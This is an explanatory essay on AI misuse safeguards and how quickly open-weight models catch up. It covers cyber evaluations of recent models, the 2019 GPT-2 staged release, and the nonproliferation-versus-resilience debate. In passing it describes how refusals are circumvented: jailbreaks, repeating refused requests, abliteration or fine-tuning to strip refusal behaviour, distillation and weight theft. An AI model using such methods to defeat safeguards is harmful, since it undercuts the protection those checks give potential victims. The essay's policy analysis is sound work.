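# Are temporary safeguards against AI misuse worth their cost when rival models catch up within months?

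## How misuse safeguards work and how fast capabilities spread

Misuse safeguards are measures that AI developers, and sometimes governments, take to try to stop people from using an AI model to do serious harm, mainly breaking into computer systems or making biological weapons. They range from training a model to decline dangerous requests to withholding it from the public. The developers of the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, apply these safeguards to closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Other companies, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights (the numbers that hold what a model has learned), run the model privately and alter it.

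Open-weight models have so far trailed the best closed ones by some months. When one catches up, a person whom OpenAI or Anthropic refused can get comparable help elsewhere, so safeguards on closed models are usually temporary. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. This interval is also called an adaptation buffer, because society can use it to prepare for the capability's spread.

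The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking ability of advanced models since 2023. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps it had observed. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described the lag between closed and open-weight models as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get the same ability without the safeguards.

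### From trained refusals to delayed release

The mildest safeguard is the trained refusal. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining dangerous requests, which builds the tendency to refuse into its weights. This safeguard works only when a request looks dangerous. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the counterpart of UK AISI, tested this on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a jailbreak (a prompt worded to get round refusals). It refused none of the ten tasks that asked for working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without stating a malicious purpose. Repeating a request can also get past a refusal. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally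 declined UK AISI's tasks, the testers asked again.

A classifier is a separate program that screens what goes into a model and what comes out, and blocks or reroutes whatever it scores as risky. Because it sits outside the model, the developer can update it in an afternoon without retraining the model. Its typical fault is over-refusal, which means blocking a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. In security work, the two requests can be identical. Several companies added extra safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

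Developers monitor accounts for patterns of misuse that show up across many requests but not in any single message, and ban the accounts they catch. The ban comes after the user has already received some help, and a banned user can open another account unless the developer checks who its customers are.

Under vetted access, the developer gives a model, or a less restricted version of it, only to users or organisations it has checked. OpenAI was preparing such a programme in December 2025. Its models' score on capture-the-flag hacking puzzles had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. The aim is to give chosen defenders a capability before attackers have it, but a hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may not be among those chosen.

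Delayed release is the strictest safeguard. For a time, the developer gives the model to nobody outside the company, or to only a handful of partners. This is also the only strong safeguard available to a company that plans to publish its model's weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments while it withheld the weights. The delay lasted two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with the standing registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models.

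Every safeguard described here except trained refusal depends on the developer keeping control of the weights. A classifier can screen only the traffic that passes through the developer's servers, and a ban does not stop someone who runs a private copy. A developer that keeps its weights private can update its filters, revoke access, monitor usage or shut the system down, but Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that it can do none of this once users have downloaded the weights. Developers also cannot take back an open release. Trained refusal stays with the weights, but whoever holds them can remove it through further training on a small set of examples or through "abliteration", an edit to the parameters that strips out refusal behaviour. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that users sometimes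 weaken a model's safety training by accident while adapting it to their own work.

### How a capability spreads

A developer can restrict only its own models, so the quickest way around a restriction is often to use a rival's. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports UK AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from end to end. By late July, four publicly released closed models had done so. Rivals' closed models also have safeguards, but a determined user will look for the model with the loosest ones.

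An open-weight release entirely removes the developer's control over who can use the model. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it.

Distillation partially copies a model by training another on its outputs. A company sends a stronger model many requests, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones, without needing the original's weights. According to a White House memorandum of April 2026, models distilled covertly do not reproduce the original's full performance but can look comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Access controls slow distillation because it requires a large volume of answers, which are hard to collect from a model that only a few vetted organisations can query.

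Someone who stole a model's weights would have its capabilities immediately, without waiting for rival models to catch up, and possibly without anyone else knowing. Securing weights against theft should therefore count as a misuse safeguard, even though it doesn't affect customers.

Capabilities also spread because training a model of a given ability takes less computation over time. This route is the slowest and probably the hardest to close. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, though it marks the figure as speculative. For Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released openly less than six months later, it gives 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as much. The two models score 150.0 and 148.2 on Epoch's general index, and the difference is well within the margin of error. A developer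 may not need a new large training run to improve a model. GLM-5.3, announced two months after GLM-5.2, uses the same base model, and its developer, Z.ai, attributes every gain to the later stages of training, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*.

### Measuring the lag

The most cited general measurement of how far open-weight models trail the leading models comes from Epoch AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one score per model. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. That day's gap is the number of days since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and refitted the index. It treated the leading model as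 not significantly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. The average gap was four months, or 8 index points. Epoch had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

The 5% rule makes open models' lag look shorter. When Epoch instead required the open model to score higher than the model it was catching up to, the estimated lag rose from four months to six.

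UK AISI measured only hacking ability, and did so more directly. It gave models 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each, and matched each open model to an earlier closed model that had done about as well. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. UK AISI also used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. From these results, the institute estimated in July 2026 that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had shown a gap of 6 to 10 months.

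Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the latest estimate in months of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking, from 16 October 2026. It puts GLM-5.3, the top open model on its hacking index, level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the security research firm Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months in the spring. Lyptus used a different method, which rates models by how long their tasks take human experts.

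UK AISI's estimate of a 4 to 7 month gap and Epoch AI's later estimate of 6 to 7 months come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened over the summer. Epoch AI built its hacking index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model constructs exploits, a weak spot of open models. The gap also varies by skill, even for a single model. Overall, CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with a closed model six months older, but on hacking it was level with one only four months older.

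The measured gap depends at least as much on who picks the benchmarks. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April with a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting these to the results puts every model on one scale. DeepSeek's model looked about two months behind on the results DeepSeek had chosen to publish, but eight months behind on CAISI's suite, which was fixed in advance and partly secret. This is probably because developers tune their models towards tests they can see. V4 Pro got 90% to Opus 4.6's 91% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, but 44% to Opus 4.6's 60% on a non-public programming test. Epoch warns that its own estimate of four months is probably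 too low, both because of this tuning and because closed developers do not always release their best models.

The estimates also measure the lag at different times. UK AISI compares release dates, so it measures the gap on the day an open model appears, when the gap is smallest. Epoch AI averages over every day, including the weeks when closed developers have moved ahead and no new open model has come out. With the same scores, Epoch's averaging would give a longer lag, and only its lenient rule for what counts as catching up lowers the estimate. Epoch also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14, but this figure doesn't isolate the lag of open models because it includes closed Chinese models.

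All of these numbers measure the age of the closed models that today's best open model can match, so they can't tell us when an open model will match today's best closed one. UK AISI says explicitly that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of April 2026. On Epoch's hacking index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so an open model advancing at the old pace would take about seven months longer than usual to reach it. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of that class within six to twelve months.

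### What a lag in months leaves out

Comparing models by capability alone leaves out price. At advertised rates, a full-length run on UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about seventy V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run. Spending more improves results. Lyptus found that giving GPT-5.3-Codex five times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and developers bill for) raised the length of tasks it could complete from about 3 hours of an expert's time to 10.5 hours. But lower prices don't close the whole gap. V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than a mid-range closed model seven months older, and GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for eleven steps and then stalled.

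The tools around the model can matter more than the model. The security company Semgrep tested GLM-5.2 on finding a common flaw in which a website fails to check whether a user may see a requested record. With only a plain prompt, the open model scored 39% on a combined measure of precision and coverage, against 37% for the best Claude model running inside Anthropic's own coding tool. Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media that the biggest differences in results came from the software that scopes the code and points the model at real attack surfaces. Anyone can build such software around an open model and improve it without waiting for a new model release. Dennison also said that finding flaws was never the hard part, and that no open model was then close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit.

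The gap is wider on long attacks than on short tasks. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's next model, in July 2026 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models. On 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, it never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20.

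The pattern continued in November, when Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reported WIRED's account of tests by the evaluation company Vals. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives across two simulated break-ins, and a downloadable DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to go through one company's network to reach another's, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model.

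The risk also depends on who is using the model. UK AISI's simulated attack begins after the intruder is inside the network, and it has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real attack, someone has to get into the network and avoid detection, and a skilled criminal will get more from a mediocre model than a beginner will from a good one. Zhang criticizes current testing because it mostly leaves this attacker unspecified. Attackers also need hardware to run the model. CAISI needed data-centre processors for GLM-5.2, although Epoch finds that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

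However, UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with outer safeguards such as classifiers switched off, to measure their full ability. The public does not get those versions. For an attacker who cannot get past the safeguards, an open model that is six months behind on the benchmark may already be the best hacking model available.

### Counting benefit and cost

The benefit of a temporary safeguard is the harm it prevents during the delay, plus any lasting protection people build in that time. The downside is the legitimate use it blocks, plus any use that moves to less supervised models.

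A safeguard avoids harm only if the would-be attacker has no other model or method good enough for the purpose. Its effect depends on the uplift, meaning how much the withheld model would have raised the attacker's chance of success compared with having no model, and on how much of that uplift they can get elsewhere. Refusing a fraudster who does well enough with last year's open model avoids no harm. Delay alone mostly postpones harm. An attack that would have come in March comes in September, which is better for the victim but well short of prevention.

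Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from lasting protection, since a fixed flaw stays fixed after every attacker has a capable model. But fixes help only if they reach the people at risk. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of open releases, observes that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. A six-month buffer does very little for a hospital that installs nothing during that time.

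Misuse safeguards have drawbacks from the first day, and these fall partly on defenders. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, explain that their security company, Hacktron, began testing open models because closed ones blocked its work, sometimes without telling the user. They sell a product that depends on such models, so their account is better evidence of why customers leave than of how many do. Leaving is mostly an inconvenience for a defender, but when an attacker leaves, the provider can no longer spot the pattern of misuse and close the account. The same refusal can therefore prevent some harm and make the rest harder to detect.

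A restriction prevents less harm as substitutes for the restricted model improve, and this happens sooner for simple fraud than for a long intrusion into a defended network. But the restriction continues to hinder legitimate users until the developer lifts it.

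## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 and declined to publish it, beginning the best-known early attempt to gain time by withholding a language model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calls the episode the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument.

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, the model could continue in the same style for a page or more. It produced a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but could do badly on technical ones. It also sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters.

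OpenAI worried that GPT-2 would make fake text cheaper to produce. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing as things people might automate with such a model. OpenAI therefore published a much smaller version and withheld the full weights, the training code and the dataset. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the matter. GPT-2 had no trained refusals or classifier, so delaying the full release was the only safeguard.

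### Four sizes in nine months

The February model had 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full size. In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release and published a version with 355 million. One with 774 million followed in August, and on 5 November, as the technology news site Synced (2019) reported that day, OpenAI published the full model with its code and weights. (OpenAI had first given the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

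Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how much human work that still took, how soon others would replicate the model, and what evidence of misuse existed. It judged that many groups could already train something as good as the 355-million-parameter version, so withholding it would have protected very little. OpenAI shared the two larger models with selected partners, and by August it had written a standard legal agreement for doing so. Four universities and research centres signed it: Cornell, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, the University of Oregon, which worked on measuring bias, and the University of Texas at Austin, which worked on detection.

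Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell tested whether people believed GPT-2's articles. In one group, 72% of readers judged them credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the result applies to a model with a human editor. Cornell later scored the different sizes for credibility out of ten. The 355-million-parameter model got 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small gain between the last two as a reason to release the full model. This was a sensible use of the stages, since each size gave some idea of what the next would add. But the scores measured how convincing a single text was, and OpenAI's main worry had been how cheaply someone could produce many of them.

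The Middlebury researchers trained versions of GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and showed that these versions could generate propaganda for each ideology. They didn't find extremists using GPT-2 this way.

Detectors were the closest thing to a defence that anyone built in those months. OpenAI estimated in August that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and that existing methods reached the low to mid-90s, or less if someone had trained the generator further. The detector it published in November caught about 95% of the full model's text. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day, 10,000 of them machine-written. A detector that is wrong about 5% of each kind would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so most of the flagged posts would be human. A detector that is 99.9% accurate would flag 9,990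 machine-written posts and 990 human ones. OpenAI concluded that automatic detection needed to be combined with human judgement, metadata (information about where a text came from) and public education. It also acknowledged that publishing the detector would help people evade it.

OpenAI also watched for misuse after each release. By August it had found no malicious use, and it had seen people build tools for completing computer code, correcting grammar and answering medical questions. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse", only some discussion of spam and phishing, but added that it could not know of every threat. That caveat matters because competent spammers have no reason to advertise their tools, and the detectors that might have exposed them were the ones OpenAI had just judged inadequate.

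Another weakness of the partner studies was that OpenAI chose the partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by a group of Stanford researchers, proposed that a neutral board should decide who gets early access in a staged release. Otherwise, auditors may fear losing access if they publish something unflattering.

### How long the withholding lasted

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model of GPT-2's full size in April and May 2019, within four months of the announcement. By his account in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he had never worked with this kind of model. The project took him around 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, plus a large amount of computing that Google donated. His post gives no test scores, so it is better evidence that a student could train a model of this size than that his model matched OpenAI's.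 He planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

In August 2019, OpenAI wrote that more than five groups had told it they had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size model. Some developers copied OpenAI's approach. Hugging Face, a company that builds and hosts language models, chose not to release the large GPT-2. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of Grover, their own generator of fake news. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a version of its text generator that matched the size of the GPT-2 model then available.

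This restraint ended in August, when Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who disagreed with it, put the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy online. They were master's students at Brown University and had no experience of language modelling when they trained it. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, valued the computing at about $50,000, which Google had again donated. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried. The paper argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being hard to copy, and that an overwhelming number of interested parties could do what they had done.

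So withholding the full model delayed a capable group by four months at most, and everyone else by a little over six. For at least the last nine weeks, OpenAI was holding back a model whose near-equivalent anyone could download. In November it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release to study. By then Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was withholding. Training costs kept falling. In 2024, the programmer Simon Willison reported a method for training the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison (2024)).

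### Rehearsal or false alarm

Defenders of the staged release at the time mostly valued it as practice. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry body to which OpenAI belonged, who called the release a useful experiment that had got researchers to debate when to publish risky work. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research, and that someone had to create them where none existed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little in this case because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent.

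On this reading the delay also did little harm, since people could build useful things with the smaller models. But VentureBeat reported complaints that it hurt scientists who lacked the resources to replicate the model. Cohen argued that withholding slowed work on countermeasures more than replication, because a model like GPT-2 was the best available tool for detecting its own output. OpenAI's findings partly support his argument: detectors became more accurate when researchers trained them on text from larger models. OpenAI had tried to make up for this in May by publishing about 250,000 sample texts from each size at each of its settings, including the sizes it was still withholding.

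The less flattering reading is that OpenAI guarded against a danger that never arrived, and that its warning made the next one easier to dismiss. Critics were already calling the release a publicity stunt in 2019. Most of the facts are the same under both readings, including that the delay itself prevented little or no harm. The disagreement is over whether the norm survived and whether the false alarm did damage, and one could check both.

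Staged release kept its advocates, but the norm weakened in practice. When Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, it offered a hosted version first and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a review of release methods. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* found no major developer after OpenAI that had judged a model too dangerous for the public until Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, seven years after GPT-2.

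Evidence that the staged release of GPT-2 did damage would be a defender who left a flaw unfixed, or a government that did nothing, because the release had led them to discount later warnings about AI. Columnists who cite the release are much weaker evidence, since they might have been just as sceptical without it.

A jump in machine-written spam or propaganda after the August or November releases would have shown that the delay had been protecting people. OpenAI saw no jump, but its means of detecting one were poor. The lack of a visible jump in 2019 also does not settle whether the fear was mistaken or only early, because OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely once the text grew more reliable. Far better text generators have since reached the public. In 2026, The Indian Express' *Mythos shock* said that the concerns about GPT-2 had seemed "somewhat overblown", which is probably fair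 if the standard is a visible catastrophe. It is harder to say how much ordinary fraud and junk text the generators have added, since machine-written spam looks much like any other spam.

Clark looked back ruefully on the episode in 2024. In remarks quoted by Willison, he wrote that the timing and severity of harms are hard to predict, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy in the present. He also warned that governments rarely give back powers once they have them. But he stood by one recommendation from February 2019, that governments should systematically monitor the effects and spread of AI. If any government had been counting machine-written fraud before and after November 2019, there would be much less room for argument over what the delay achieved.

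### GPT-2 as a precedent in 2026

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, both its critics and its defenders compared the decision to the staged release of GPT-2. One link between the two cases was Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and had been OpenAI's research director and signed the 2019 announcement. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, treated the two cases as the same routine. In his account, Anthropic frightened the press, added some guardrails and then sold the model to anyone who could pay. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* opened with GPT-2 but argued that Amodei's new warnings should not be dismissed. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recalled that the industry had scoffed in 2019, and said that this time there was real evidence.

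Later accounts have oversimplified the precedent. The Indian Express attributes the phrase "too dangerous to release" to Amodei in 2019, and The Decoder attributes it to OpenAI, but the phrase does not appear in the February announcement. OpenAI said there that it had concerns about malicious uses and might be making a mistake. That is a much weaker claim, so getting it wrong was a smaller error.

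Even an accurate account of GPT-2's release would be a poor guide to the value of delay in 2026. The harm that OpenAI feared in 2019 was spread thinly over all readers, and there was no list of things to fix. OpenAI advised the public to be more sceptical of text found online, a task with no clear end. Commey's condition for a useful head start is that the chosen defenders finish putting their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. A substitute for GPT-2 was online in August and the full release came in November, but the defenders had nothing they could finish. By contrast, Mythos Preview found thousands of specific flaws in specific programs, and under Project Glasswing Anthropic gave it early to companies that could repair them.

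OpenAI also knew much less than Anthropic about what it was withholding. *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* (Romero, 2026) describes the caution of 2019 as "born out of ignorance", whereas Anthropic was concerned about a specific ability and could point to its results. That makes Anthropic's later warning easier to check, but whether the restriction worked depends on how many of the flaws people repaired in time.

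Catching up has also become more expensive. Two students matched GPT-2 using donated computing, and several other groups could have done the same. Matching the best models of 2026 takes a company with a lot of money and hardware, so the length of the delay now depends on a few firms and what they choose to publish. One of them, Z.ai, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, a much shorter version of OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. The time needed to catch up has nonetheless stayed about the same. A downloadable equivalent of GPT-2 appeared a little over six months after its announcement, and in July 2026 UK AISI measured a gap of four to seven months for hacking ability.

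## When a delay helps defenders more than attackers

Holding back a dangerous AI capability helps only if people use the time well, and in 2025 experts disagreed about how much time there would be. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that governments keep such capabilities away from terrorists and small hostile states, much as they guard nuclear material. Helen Toner replied in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that this would fail and would greatly restrict people's freedom. She wanted society to use the time before a capability spreads to make itself more resilient.

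In a 2026 preprint, Daniel Commey gave a way to work out whether a particular delay is long enough, which neither side had offered. His numbers are assumptions, but his formulas show which facts the answer depends on.

### The case for keeping capabilities from spreading

Hendrycks and colleagues want a technology to spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers. But they think attackers have the advantage with biological weapons and with attacks on infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. A pathogen copies itself and spreads while researchers are still working on a treatment. Infrastructure operators often run software that nobody has patched for years, sometimes decades, because they can't interrupt a running system, their supplier has gone out of business, or their other equipment works only with the old version. An attacker needs to find just one flaw that the operator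 has missed. Hendrycks and colleagues make an exception for software that updates often, such as the Chrome browser.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect defenders to lose in these areas, so they want to limit what attackers can get. They would treat the chips that train and run AI models like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming each buyer, inspectors would check that the chips were where the buyer said, and the chips could report their location and shut down in the wrong country. Developers would guard their models' weights against well-funded terrorists and against employees who might want to publish them. The paper's authors don't think companies can realistically keep weights from the most capable states, and they warn that trying would drive away the foreign researchers that American companies depend on. Models open to the public would have refusals, filters and identity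 checks, and people with a legitimate need, such as virologists, would get access after vetting.

The most important proposal for open-weight models is an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. Hendrycks and colleagues think that publishing such weights may be far more dangerous than losing them to a rival superpower, because nobody can recall published weights and terrorists are much more likely than governments to make biological weapons. They expect governments to agree to a ban out of self-interest. The United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons despite bitter rivalry, because none of them gained from letting terrorists get such weapons.

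### The case for using the lag

Toner accepts most of these premises. She agrees that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people will try, that society can't yet reliably stop them, and that one success could kill thousands or millions. But she rejects the conclusion that denying access is the only way to manage the danger.

Toner's main reason is that catching up gets cheaper. Each year the best model costs more to train, but matching any given level of ability costs less. A government can therefore monitor the most advanced projects by looking for a few enormous computing clusters. Stopping novices from getting help with hacking the power grid is much harder, because that level of ability stays dangerous while the hardware needed to reach it shrinks. Toner says a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end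 gaming chip only a couple of years later. Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less, which suggests that her estimate was, if anything, cautious.

She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. At first, inspectors would watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Each year the controls would become more intrusive and less effective. Nuclear technology did not develop that way, but she argues that AI does. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) raises a related objection, that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

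Toner also criticizes open-source advocates who stop at this point, because showing that a ban would fail does not reduce the danger. She proposes treating the lag as an adaptation buffer, meaning time to prepare. For software, she suggests training infrastructure operators, building defensive tools on the best available models, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, developing broad vaccines, and watching for outbreaks. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch. Much of this work doesn't require AI. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already urged governments to reduce the harm from AI that has spread as well as limit its spread. They argued that such limits become less feasible as more companies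 develop advanced AI, and that the limits block good uses along with bad ones.

The buffer can also begin before a developer restricts anything. *Helen Toner*, the Cognitive Revolution's introduction to a podcast interview with her, counts it from the first demonstration of a capability. In her own article, Toner counts it from when people can clearly forecast the capability. She thought AI companies' tests had already made such a forecast possible for models that help novices make known pathogens, so the time to prepare had started. On this view, a developer can lengthen the buffer by testing earlier as well as by releasing later. Toner supports keeping the strongest models private until open-weight equivalents appear, and would count that as limited nonproliferation.

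### How far apart the two sides are

In the appendix to the expert version of their strategy paper, Hendrycks and colleagues describe nonproliferation as a temporary defence that gives policymakers time to build resilience. Toner had read the paper as a plan to prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities indefinitely, but she is open to including each of its measures in a wider strategy. She also reports that other people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, often say they want a delay of a year or two. Both sides therefore want some restriction and some preparation, but they disagree about how much control is worth imposing and for how long.

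The best reply to Toner is that a buffer of several months does little for a water company that needs ten years to replace its old control system. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short or the changes too hard to make. She also concedes that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all. If AI advances so fast that several such threats arrive at once, she is pessimistic about society's chances.

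Toner's best answer is that the water company is a problem for her opponents too. A restriction that protected it would also have to last ten years, while the capability kept getting cheaper. Neither side has a good plan for defenders this slow. Restriction would give them some time, but they would need to use it to replace the system, as she recommends.

Another dispute is over how easily a strategy of denial can fail. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that they propose many overlapping measures and don't expect any one of them to be perfect. That answer works well for jailbreaks and smuggled chips but less well for a company that publishes comparable weights, because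 filters, identity checks and secure servers protect only models that somebody still controls. As Commey notes, American chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

Much of the plan depends on governments agreeing to limit publication, but both the American and Chinese governments have promoted open models. According to Commey, the American action plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models, and a Chinese plan from the same month calls for open-source communities across borders. A ban limited to expert virology might still be possible, since it would leave most open models alone. A similar ban for hacking would be much harder to agree on, because companies need the same skill to find and fix flaws that attackers use to find them.

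By 2026, people were also applying the idea of a buffer to governments. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, argued that the Trump administration had a limited time to hire technical staff, prepare for new kinds of misuse and standardise how it evaluates open models.

### Who finds a substitute first

Commey first asks whom a restriction actually delays, a question both sides had mostly passed over. He separates three groups. Well-resourced attackers, such as state agencies or organised criminal groups, can try to get the withheld capability another way, for example by stealing the weights, distilling the model, buying access through a middleman or using a foreign model. Ordinary defenders, such as hospitals and volunteer software maintainers, can look for substitutes too but often have fewer ways to get them. Low-skilled attackers mostly use whatever is publicly available.

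Suppose a developer restricts its model, and each well-resourced attacker and each ordinary defender finds an adequate substitute at a random time. Commey gives attackers a rate λ_S and defenders a rate λ_D, both per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. His starting values are 0.95 for attackers, an average wait of about 12.6 months, and 0.70 for defenders, about 17 months. The chance that someone has found a substitute by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which after six months is 38% for attackers and 30% for defenders. At these rates, an ordinary defender finds a substitute before a well-resourced attacker 42% of the time.

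If a criminal group has a small chance of theft, a small chance of buying access and a larger chance of using a foreign model, its total rate of gaining access is the sum of the three rates. In Commey's account, a group also searches harder when access is worth more to it and searching costs less. That is one reason to expect attackers to gain access faster than defenders, because a criminal can sell what a model helps to steal, while a volunteer maintainer earns nothing from a secure library. Publishing a model's weights doesn't make access equal either. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after opening its hosted version, but it recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run the model. A hospital or a poor criminal could download the weights that week and still be unable to use them.

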